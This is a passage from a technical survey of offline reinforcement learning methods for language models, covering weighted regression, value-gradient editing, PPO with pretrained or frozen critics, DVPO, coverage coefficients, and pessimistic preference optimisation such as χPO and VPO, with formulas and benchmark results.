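Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found a similar pattern in simulated robots. They compared AWR with a method that directly adjusts the policy to increase the learned action value, with an added term for imitating the logged actions. The second method matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, sometimes by a lot, scoring 131 against 78 on one running task. They conclude that how the policy is extracted from the values often matters more than how the values were learned. Robot actions are continuous,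 unlike text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

### What is lost with the bad responses

Dropping bad responses loses useful information in practice, because the log covers few of the possible responses. If a network could fit the target exactly, dropping them would often do no harm, since raising the probability of good responses lowers that of all others. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 20 attempts. Training on only the two successes lowers the probability of other solutions more or less indiscriminately, whereas the 18 failures show which mistakes the model tends to make. If all 20 attempts fail, A-LoL learns nothing from them. AWR does worse because it trains the model to imitate all 20. An accurate value for that problem is 0, so every failure has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1.

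Giving bad responses a negative weight makes training on a fixed log unstable. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the loss can fall without limit as a bad response's probability approaches zero. In online training, the model would stop generating that response, so training would stop lowering its probability. In a fixed log, the response stays in the data, and training keeps lowering its probability until this damages the model.

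The TOPR method gives good responses a weight of 1, as in fine-tuning, and multiplies the push against bad ones by $\min(\pi_\theta/\mu,\,1)$. Once a bad response is 100 times less likely than under the behaviour policy, the push is 100 times weaker. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, TOPR kept improving as the policy moved away from the data. Performance declined sharply with plain negative weights, and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than both but much worse than TOPR. TOPR needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it doesn't suit a log from unknown models.

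Another way to keep the bad responses in the training data is to label them. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a robot-control model, trains on all its data by ordinary imitation, with an extra input that indicates whether each action's advantage was high or low. Setting this input to high at run time steers the model towards the better actions. A developer could do the same with a text label in the prompt.

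### Value Gradient Flow

All the weighted methods stay close to what the log or the reference policy already contains. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, try to go further by editing responses after the model has written them. Their method, VGF, trains no new policy. The reference policy writes a few responses (five in most of their experiments), and VGF represents each one as a set of continuous vectors $u_i$, such as its token embeddings. It then moves them in the direction that raises the score $R$ from a reward model:

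$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(u_j,u_i)\,\nabla_{u_j} R(x,u_j).$$

The function $k$ is larger for similar responses, so each response moves along its own gradient and those of its neighbours. After a fixed number of steps, VGF converts the vectors back into text and returns the response with the highest score. With zero steps, this is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

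There is no KL penalty. The number and size of the steps limit how far a response can move, and a developer can change both without retraining.

Xu and colleagues tested VGF with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model trained on logged comparisons. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with reference summaries of Reddit posts and with the preferred responses in the helpful-and-harmless dataset.

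| Method | Summaries, win rate | Dialogue, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 45.5% |
| Best-of-$N$ | 58.3% | 49.0% |
| DPO | 61.2% | 51.5% |
| VGF | **68.1%** | **59.0%** |

VGF leads DPO by about seven points on both tasks. The comparison with best-of-$N$ is the most informative, because both methods use a reward model to improve the reference policy's samples. Moving the responses, as VGF does, added about ten points. PPO did worse on dialogue than the model it started from, which suggests poor tuning. The model is small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues give no uncertainties for these results.

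Following a reward model's gradient also readily exploits the model's errors. Here a different model judged the responses, so the gains probably do not come only from exploited errors, but taking more steps would increase that risk. In the robot experiments, the best number of steps varied by task, and zero was safer where the value function was unreliable away from the data. Xu and colleagues also expect VGF to struggle when the reference policy mostly produces poor responses, because every edit starts from one of its responses.

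## PPO with a value model trained in advance

Training on weighted logged responses keeps a model close to the log, whereas PPO uses new responses that the policy generates throughout training. A value model helps determine which tokens in those responses should become more likely. A developer can train this value model on the log beforehand. The value learning is then offline, but the policy updates still require new responses.

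### The clipped objective

For each token in a new response, PPO compares the current policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the batch:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

$\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of +0.5. Its term starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 when the token has become 1.2 times as likely. Making the token even more likely doesn't increase the term further. If other updates have made the token less likely, say $\rho_t = 0.7$, the term is 0.35 and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient stops pushing the probability down once $\rho_t$ falls to 0.8. The clip limits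 how far one batch can move the policy, but the policy can still move far over many batches. A KL penalty, if the developer includes one, limits the total distance from the reference policy.

The advantages usually come from generalised advantage estimation. With $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the estimated value of the text before it, so the critic supplies only a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the change in estimated value when the token is added, and the final reward directly affects only the last token. At the usual setting of 0.95, the final reward has little direct effect on tokens more than about a hundred from the end.

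### Why the critic causes trouble

PPO's critic is usually a second language model that outputs a single number. It learns by regression on the returns of the latest responses while the policy is changing.

An untrained critic can be very inaccurate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tracked a critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, explained variance started at −32, so the errors had 33 times the variance of the rewards. After 800 training steps it was about 0.55.

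Starting the critic from a reward model causes a more systematic error, because reward models tend to score unfinished text low. The estimates rise as the response goes on, and generalised advantage estimation counts each rise as a gain. If the estimates rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token far from the end gets an extra advantage of 0.20, but the fifth token from the end gets only 0.05. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for a collapse they saw in long mathematical reasoning. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

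Even a good critic goes out of date as the policy improves. Suppose the policy's success rate on a problem rises from 60% to 90% while the critic's estimate stays at 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, right answers get an advantage of +0.4 and wrong ones −0.6, instead of +0.1 and −0.9. This adds noise but doesn't bias the gradient, because the responses come from the current policy. With a smaller $\lambda$, outdated values also misplace credit between tokens. (Yuan and colleagues argue that plugging in any value function adds no bias. That holds for the baseline, but not for the later values that $\lambda < 1$ brings into the return.)

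Many developers have therefore dropped the critic. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the compute it requires and its frequent failures when rewards are sparse and reasoning is long.

### DVPO: train the value model once, then freeze it

In *Lean and Mean*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping the critic but no longer updating it. They further developed the method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*.

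First, they train a global value model (GVM) on logged responses. It estimates the action value $Q_\phi(\tau, s, a)$, where $\tau$ is a sample of question-answer pairs from the policy that will finish the response. The sample is meant to show the model how capable that policy is. Write $q_t$ for the GVM's estimate at the $t$-th token of a response, $T$ for the number of tokens and $R$ for the final reward. With no discount, the one-step temporal-difference loss for a logged response is

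$$L(\phi) = \sum_{t<T}\big(q_{t+1} - q_t\big)^2 + \big(R - q_T\big)^2.$$

The next token always comes from the log, so the GVM learns the value of the behaviour policy. Unlike ILQL, it doesn't account for better choices later in the response.

They then freeze the GVM and train the policy with PPO's clipped objective. The policy writes new responses, the GVM gives every token a value $q_t$, and the advantage is that value after normalisation across the batch:

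$$\hat A_t = \frac{q_t - \mu_B}{\sigma_B + \epsilon'},$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation and $\epsilon'$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. No reward model scores the finished response.

The paper calls this an advantage, but the formula doesn't subtract the value of the text before the token, as an advantage usually does. If the value is 0.8 both before and after a token, the token made no difference and its true advantage is 0. With a batch mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, DVPO gives it +1. Over many samples that continue the same text, the effect of this extra +1 cancels out, because the other possible next tokens get a similar amount. But very few responses in a batch share the same text, so in practice the extra amount adds noise that an ordinary baseline would remove.

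### How well DVPO worked

The strongest results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. Language models judged its answers to two sets of open-ended questions.

| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3 | 34.98 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 40.32 |
| DVPO | **39.2** | **42.59** |

DVPO's lead over PPO on AlpacaEval is large. Its leads of 2.9 points over PPO on Arena-Hard and 2.3 over DPO on AlpacaEval are less certain. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and AlpacaEval 805, so each score has a standard error of around two points. Changing the KL coefficient between 0.01 and 0.10 moved DVPO's scores by up to 1.7 points, but its lowest scores were still higher than those of PPO and DPO.

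With Mistral-7B-Instruct, DVPO scored 24.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.9 for ReMax, which gives every token the same reward, and 16.3 for DPO. On AlpacaEval, DVPO and DPO scored nearly the same, at 27.43 and 26.80. These runs used UltraRM, an existing reward model, to label the GVM's training data, so DVPO still needed a reward model before policy training began.

The gains were small when Huang and colleagues started from base models. They used 30% of UltraFeedback for supervised fine-tuning, 50% to train the reward or value model, and 20% to train the policy. The 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 after fine-tuning to 11.8 with DVPO and 11.7 with PPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.4 to 15.1 with DVPO and 13.5 with PPO. With the same data, DVPO therefore roughly matches PPO and may do somewhat better with the smaller model.

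The case for DVPO also depends on the quality of its value estimates. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the 8-billion-parameter GVM gave the better response a higher average value 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. This test favours the GVM because it was trained on similar responses, while PPO's critic is trained to predict how the current policy's own responses will turn out, not to rank other models' responses.

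One published example raises doubts about the token values. The prompt is a question about whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. One response begins "Beijing is not an island" and another "Beijing is an island". Huang and colleagues point out that "not" gets a high value of 0.21. But the responses are identical through the word "is", where the GVM's values are −0.26 in one and −0.62 in the other. The same text should have the same value under the same policy, so this difference, which is nearly as large as the jump at "not", is either noise or the result of conditioning on different samples $\tau$.

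DVPO uses less memory and time than PPO, but the savings are slightly smaller than claimed. PPO holds four models in memory and trains two of them, while DVPO holds three and trains one. The paper's text gives savings of 30–40% in memory and 30–45% in time, but the measured savings are 23–34% in memory and 32–44% in time.

| Method | Memory per GPU, 8B | Time per step, 8B | Memory per GPU, 3B | Time per step, 3B |
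|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0 GB | 70.2 s | 41.4 GB | 23.0 s |
| ReMax | 61.2 GB | 66.0 s | 26.9 GB | 44.1 s |
| GRPO | 64.4 GB | 57.9 s | 28.2 GB | 22.2 s |
| DVPO | 60.5 GB | 48.0 s | 27.5 GB | 13.0 s |

DVPO uses about as much memory as ReMax and GRPO, which have no critic, so its advantage over them is speed. It also needed fewer steps than PPO. On the larger model, PPO's reward peaked after 1,250 steps and DVPO's after about 810, which works out to roughly 24 and 11 hours. These times exclude the earlier training of the reward model and the GVM.

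### Can a frozen value model replace a reward model and a critic?

Huang and colleagues argue that freezing the value model loses nothing, because PPO receives no human feedback beyond what the developer has already collected. The reward model is fixed, and the critic only estimates values from the reward model's scores. They conclude that a developer might as well learn the values directly.

Their lemma makes this precise. Let $\tilde Q_R$ be the action value worked out from the reward model, $Q_\psi$ the pretrained one, and $Q^\pi$ the true action value under the current policy. Suppose

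$$|\tilde Q_R - Q^\pi| \le \epsilon_R \quad\text{and}\quad |Q_\psi - Q^\pi| \le \epsilon_Q.$$

Then, with the same baseline, the two sets of advantages differ by at most $\epsilon_R + \epsilon_Q$. The difference between the resulting policy gradients is also bounded and shrinks to zero as the errors do.

This is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which requires the frozen model to be accurate for the current policy even though that policy changes with every update. Suppose a policy can try to solve a problem by route A, which works 60% of the time, or route B, which works 20% of the time, and it picks each equally often. The value of the problem is 0.4, and the advantages of the two routes are +0.2 and −0.2. Training then improves how the policy carries out route B until it works 90% of the time. If the policy still picks each route equally often, the value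 is now 0.75, and the advantages have become −0.15 and +0.15. A reward model would give the newly successful B responses high scores, and a critic refitted to those scores would start to rate B above A, while a frozen value model would still rate A higher.

The equivalence does hold in a weaker sense. At the last token, the action value equals the reward, so a perfect value model also contains a perfect reward model. A developer could use those final values as rewards and fit a new critic to them as the policy changes. DVPO doesn't do this, and doing so would lose much of the saving.

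To handle a changing policy, Huang and colleagues train the GVM on responses from several policies, which they say lets it guide different ones. The sample $\tau$ could help too, if the developer keeps replacing it with responses from the current policy. But the GVM can learn how $\tau$ relates to success only from the policies in the log, and training aims to produce a better policy than those. The lemma's proof also assumes that the policy stays within the range of the logged data. Huang and colleagues leave improving the value model's accuracy to future work.

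Their results suggest that outdated values did little harm over about 800 steps with a KL penalty. Longer training, or training that changes the model's abilities more, would be a harder test.

### A direct test of a frozen critic

Li and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They froze the critic from step 800 of an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, after it had learned from about 560,000 checked responses. They then continued training the policy without checking any more answers, using the critic for both the baseline and the reward.

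They measured how often the value model scored a correct response above an incorrect one, which was 94% of the time for responses from early in the PPO run and 96% for those from late in the run. It ranked responses that were cut off at the length limit about as well as the rest. Its ranking of new responses also stayed accurate as training continued, as long as the training remained healthy, although the best threshold for separating right from wrong answers drifted. A frozen critic can therefore still rank responses correctly when its values have become too high or too low overall. DVPO's batch normalisation would remove a shift that affects all values equally, but not one that differs between prompts.

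Values early in a response are much less informative. After 256 tokens, the critic's values distinguished eventual successes from failures across the whole dataset about 96% of the time, but mostly because they reflected how hard each problem was. Between attempts at the same problem, they started near chance and reached 84% only after 4,096 tokens. Changes in value over the first few hundred tokens are therefore a poor guide to which attempt is going better.

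Policies can also learn to exploit a frozen critic. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores, and a policy rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues corrected the scores for length, then gave a reward of 1 above a fixed cut-off and 0 below it, so raising the score past the cut-off brought no extra reward. With this reward, training with the frozen critic matched PPO trained on checked answers. DVPO uses the value model's continuous scores, so its policy could learn to exploit them in a similar way. Its KL penalty, which Li and colleagues didn't use, gives some protection.

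This was a favourable case for freezing the critic, because it had already been trained alongside the policy for hundreds of steps in the same run. A value model trained on an old log of other models' responses would match the policy much less closely at the start.

### Pretraining the critic and then updating it

A less drastic option is to train the critic in advance and keep updating it during PPO, as Yuan and colleagues do in value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They generate fresh responses from the starting policy, which they hold fixed, and train the critic on the final rewards until its predictions stop improving much. They then start PPO with that critic and train both the policy and the critic. Logged responses from the same starting policy would work equally well for the pretraining.

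On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. These figures all use the same context length, whereas the paper's headline rise from 5.6% to 49.0% compares a run at that length with one at a longer length. More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of PPO, critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to scores of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the last one had begun to overfit.

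VC-PPO always uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets. The AIME score was 29.4% when the policy's advantages also used $\lambda = 1$, 41.3% when they used 0.95, and 41.9% when they used 0.99. Relying partly on the critic's values for later tokens therefore improved the score, even though it adds some bias.

*VAPO* builds on this method and sets the policy's $\lambda$ by the length $l$ of each response:

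$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens this gives a $\lambda$ of 0.98, and for one of 10,000 tokens 0.998. A token's advantage then depends mainly on how the critic's estimates change over roughly the next 5% of the response. Most tokens are further than that from the final reward, so their credit comes almost entirely from the critic. This probably explains why a good starting critic matters so much. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, while plain PPO scored 5. Removing value pretraining lowered the full method's score the most, to 11. Removing the separate $\lambda$ for the critic had the next largest effect, lowering the score to 33.

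*VAPO* also trains the critic at twice the policy's learning rate so that the critic can keep up with changes in the policy. Neither paper tested a frozen pretrained critic, so their results are stronger evidence for pretraining the critic than for continuing to update it.

Li and colleagues instead attribute PPO's instability to making multiple updates on each batch. Their early runs collapsed with 2 to 16 updates per batch and became stable with only one. The *VAPO* experiments made 16 updates per batch, which may have contributed to the collapse of plain PPO there. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because value pretraining prevented the collapse without reducing it.

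### Giving the value model information about the current policy

A frozen value model can also adapt if its input describes the current policy. *$V_0$* (2026) gives its value model evidence of what a policy can currently do, and the model then estimates, without retraining, that policy's success on a new prompt. It does not estimate values for partial responses.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, have the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. They pretrain this critic, then keep training it alongside the policy. They found that ordinary critics don't reliably improve with size. Critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained to predict the success of the same fixed model, had similar errors, which varied sharply between random seeds. Huang and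 colleagues reported better ranking from larger value models, but they compared only four models from different families.

In-context value learning gives the value model other responses to the same prompt. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated 32 responses to each mathematics problem with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and marked each one right or wrong. The value model can read the other responses and their marks when it estimates the value of a partial response. The average mark indicates how hard the problem is for the Qwen model, and the finished solutions help the value model predict whether the partial one will lead to a correct answer.

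When the value model estimates the value of a position, its input must not include the rest of the response. Otherwise it could output the final reward at every position, and every advantage would be zero. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by giving a model the complete response and its reward. The model's training error fell to zero, but its values did not correlate with useful token-level estimates.

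To measure accuracy, they continued each partial response eight times and compared the average result with the predicted value. For the middle third of a response, the error was 0.12 with the other responses as context and 0.29 without them. More context helped, with diminishing returns, and doubling the number of responses cut the prediction loss by about 10%.

They then trained the value model once on the offline data, froze it, and used it to compute advantages for 1,024 responses from the starting policy. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests.

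| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.48 | 72.35 |
| DPO | 14.53 | 73.20 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| PPO, in-context value model, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| PPO, in-context value model, λ = 0 | **29.27** | **84.65** |

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the better value model made little difference. With $\lambda = 0$, where nearly all the credit comes from the values, results were much worse with the ordinary model and much better with the in-context model. This result is the clearest evidence here that a value model trained in advance can be accurate enough to assign credit by itself.

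The comparison with GRPO is less even than it appears in the table. Each of the 1,024 responses came from a group of 32, and the value model had access to the scores of the other 31. The advantages therefore used information from roughly 30,000 scored responses beyond those 1,024.

The experiment also avoids the problem of a changing policy, because Manvi and colleagues computed the values once and generated no further responses during training. The run was therefore close to strictly offline, although they call the 1,024 responses online samples. They note that they tested only one small model, on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, and that the value model needs a long context window. The method also needs several marked responses to each prompt. A log of repeated attempts at mathematics problems has these, but a log of ordinary conversations usually has only one or two.

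## How much the log must cover

A model can learn from a log only about responses like those in the log. Coverage is the degree to which the log contains responses like those a given policy would generate. In most theorems about offline preference training, the number of comparisons a method needs grows as coverage gets worse.

### Measuring coverage

The usual measures start from the density ratio $\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$, which is also the importance weight. One measure takes the largest ratio and the other takes the average ratio over the policy's own responses:

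$$C^\pi_\infty = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right].$$

Both coefficients equal 1 when the policy matches the behaviour policy. In the running example, both are 2 for a policy that always gives the better response. If the worse response makes up nine out of ten logged responses, both rise to 10. The optimal policy at $\tau = 1$ gives the better response only 73% of the time, so on that log its largest ratio is 7.3 and its average ratio is 5.4.

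The average ratio limits how much an error can grow when a policy moves away from the log. If $e$ is the reward model's error on a response, rewriting the average under $\pi$ as a weighted average under $\mu$ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

If the root-mean-square error on logged responses is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 under a policy with a coefficient of 4, but could reach 1 under a policy with a coefficient of 100.

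The KL penalty bounds the ratio for the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference policy produced the log, the ratio is $e^{(r-V^*)/\tau}$, which can't exceed $e^{1/\tau}$. This bound is 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$, so it helps little at the values of $\tau$ developers commonly use.

### Covering every policy, or one good one

Some methods need the log to cover every policy the network could represent. No language model's log can do this, because the network could represent a policy that always writes the same nonsensical sentence, one the log doesn't contain. Other methods need the log to cover only one good policy. Under this single-policy guarantee, the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy that the log covers well, including the behaviour policy.

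A method can rank every logged response correctly and still produce a bad policy. In the running example with $\tau = 1$, the optimal log-ratios of the two logged responses are 0.38 and −0.62. Now we add a nonsensical third response that the reference policy never writes. If we lower both log-ratios by 2, the gap between them is still 1, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But the probabilities of the logged responses fall to 0.10 and 0.04, and the nonsensical response gets the remaining 0.86.

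Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the problem remains even if the implicit rewards must be nearly right in absolute terms, which DPO doesn't guarantee. In their construction, an error of 0.1 on both logged responses at $\tau = 0.1$ is enough to move 63% of the probability to the third response. The KL penalty on the resulting policy is infinite. They prove a similar result for IPO, even when it reaches the minimum of its loss on unlimited data. (A real language model gives every text some probability, so its penalty would be very large instead of infinite.)

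PPO avoids this failure because it computes the penalty on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the optimised policy is at most $2R'/\tau$. The log then has to cover only policies within that distance of the reference, though they concede that density ratios can still be exponentially large there. They also tried adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, this cut the divergence from 69 to 49, but the training was no longer strictly offline.

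Density ratios overstate the problem when the network generalises well. In another of their examples, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the log-probabilities are linear in these features. Suppose the log compares only the first two, raters prefer the second by a reward gap of 1, and $\tau = 1$. Linearity then implies that the third response's reward is 1 higher than the second's. DPO moves the probabilities from one-third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so both logged responses lose probability to the one that isn't in the log. This is correct if the reward is linear in the features, but otherwise the same calculation could put two-thirds of the probability on a bad response.

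### Pessimism, and why a KL penalty may not supply it

A pessimistic method judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the log, then chooses the policy that does best on this test:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r \text{ fits the log}} J(r,\pi).$$

If the log has little information about a response, at least one reward function that fits the log will give that response a low score, so the method avoids relying on it. ILQL applies roughly the same idea by penalising the values of tokens that aren't in the log.

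*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-response problem to show how a KL penalty can be insufficient. In a version with 1,000 logged comparisons, a safe response has reward 0.5, and the reference policy produces it half the time. Two rare responses have probability 0.0005 each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth response has reward 0 and the remaining probability. The network can represent only two reward functions, which differ on which rare response has reward 1.

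About one log in seven contains neither rare response, so both reward functions fit it equally well. The table compares the policies that DPO and Huang and colleagues' alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), would reach if training picked the wrong function.

| $\tau$ | DPO, probability of the overrated response | DPO, true reward | χPO, probability of the overrated response | χPO, true reward |
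|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.012 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 0.43 |

The reference policy earns 0.25, so DPO at a low $\tau$ makes the model worse. DPO works in this small problem with a well-chosen $\tau$, but a developer working strictly offline can't see the true rewards needed to choose it. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that in general no $\tau$ is enough.

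DPO fails here because its KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Raising a response's probability from 0.0005 to 0.5 adds about $3.5\tau$ to that penalty. A chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so the same change adds about $250\tau$. When the reference policy produced the log, the chi-squared divergence equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$, so this penalty directly penalises poor coverage.

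### Chi-squared preference optimisation

χPO changes one function in the DPO loss. With $w = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, it replaces $\log w$ with $\phi(w) = w + \log w$:

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\tau\phi(w_{\text{chosen}}) - \tau\phi(w_{\text{rejected}})\big]\Big).$$

The clip keeps the bracketed expression between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The new term $w$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because the best policy under a chi-squared penalty alone can give a response exactly zero probability, and the formula linking rewards to policies then no longer holds.

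The guarantee rests on several assumptions. Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The network can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty. The differences between implicit rewards never exceed some bound $V_{\max}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\tau$, the shortfall in expected reward relative to a chosen policy $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

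$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the network can represent. (A covering argument handles infinite sets.) Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the coverage coefficient takes twice as many. Only $\pi^*$ has to be well covered.

The best $\tau$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance. A standard choice that doesn't depend on it gives a weaker bound, with $C^{\pi^*}$ in place of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is also very large for large rewards (about 22,000 at $R_{\max} = 5$), because nearly unanimous comparisons reveal little about the size of a reward gap. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model rather than to their method.

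Pessimism also limits improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than 11 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. An excellent response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts would still appear at most 11 times in a million on average.

Corrupted labels add an error that more data doesn't remove. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, study a squared-loss version of χPO when an arbitrary source supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels. Their bound contains the coverage coefficient times $\alpha$, so corrupted labels do the most damage where coverage is poor. Random flips are less harmful because more data can offset them. If each label has a known 25% chance of being flipped to protect the rater's privacy, the statistical error doubles,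 and four times as many comparisons bring it back down.

### Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization

Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO) puts the pessimism into the choice of reward function. In the offline version, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, choose

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\Big\{\ell(r,\text{log}) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[V^*_r(x)\big]\Big\}.$$

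The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is the average soft value of a prompt under the reward function $r$. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, VPO favours the one whose best policy has the lowest soft value.

Comparisons don't fix the zero point, so a reward function could lower this penalty just by subtracting a constant from every reward. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The average soft value then equals $-\tau$ times the average log-ratio of the calibration policy's responses, which turns the whole objective into a loss on the policy:

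$$L_{\text{VPO}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\tau[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big) - \alpha\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\ell_\theta(y)\big].$$

The VPO loss is the DPO loss plus ordinary fine-tuning on responses from the calibration policy. These can be the chosen responses in the log, which keeps training strictly offline. In the three-response example, lowering both logged log-ratios by 2 leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the VPO loss by $2\alpha\tau$, so VPO penalises the nonsensical policy.

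The theorem assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that the fitted parameters stay bounded. With $\alpha = \sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, the shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ if the log covers the features well enough. Two factors measure this coverage. The first is how well the logged pairs cover the features of the optimal policy. The second is how well they cover the difference between the calibration policy and the policy VPO produces, so the theorem is not a pure single-policy guarantee. If the logged pairs never differ in some feature, the upper limit on the second factor grows with $N$ and the theorem may give no guarantee.

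Huang and colleagues prove that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO doesn't give a single-policy guarantee in general, and their four-response problem helps explain why. Its two reward functions are mirror images with equal soft values, so VPO's objective doesn't favour the correct one. If the network could also represent their average, which gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, VPO would select that and stop favouring the overrated response. Linear reward functions allow such averaging, but a neural network of fixed size generally doesn't.

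Cen and colleagues tested offline VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. VPO did consistently well against DPO and IPO, and did not decline with longer training as they did. The researchers built the log by pairing each correct answer with every incorrect option for that question, so it contained all the options. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of responses missing from the log.

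### When methods without pessimism learn quickly

DPO works reasonably well in practice without explicit pessimism. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that the usual theory is built around a harder target than many applications need. In earlier results, recovering the whole penalised policy to within error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ comparisons. Kang proves that on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons are enough if the reward model only has to identify the best response to each prompt.

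This result requires comparisons between responses from the reference policy, a reward class that contains the true reward function, and a minimum reward gap between the best response and every other response. The gap assumption is hard to justify for open-ended text, where changing one word often produces an equally good answer. It is more plausible when the model picks from a short list.

### Preference-based Value Optimization

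*Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) applies coverage theory to learning a value function. Its method, PVO, starts by fitting a reward model $\hat r$ to comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The comparisons show only which trajectory has the higher total reward, so the model's reward for a single step may be badly wrong even when the totals are right. Ordinary temporal-difference learning fits values to those single-step rewards.

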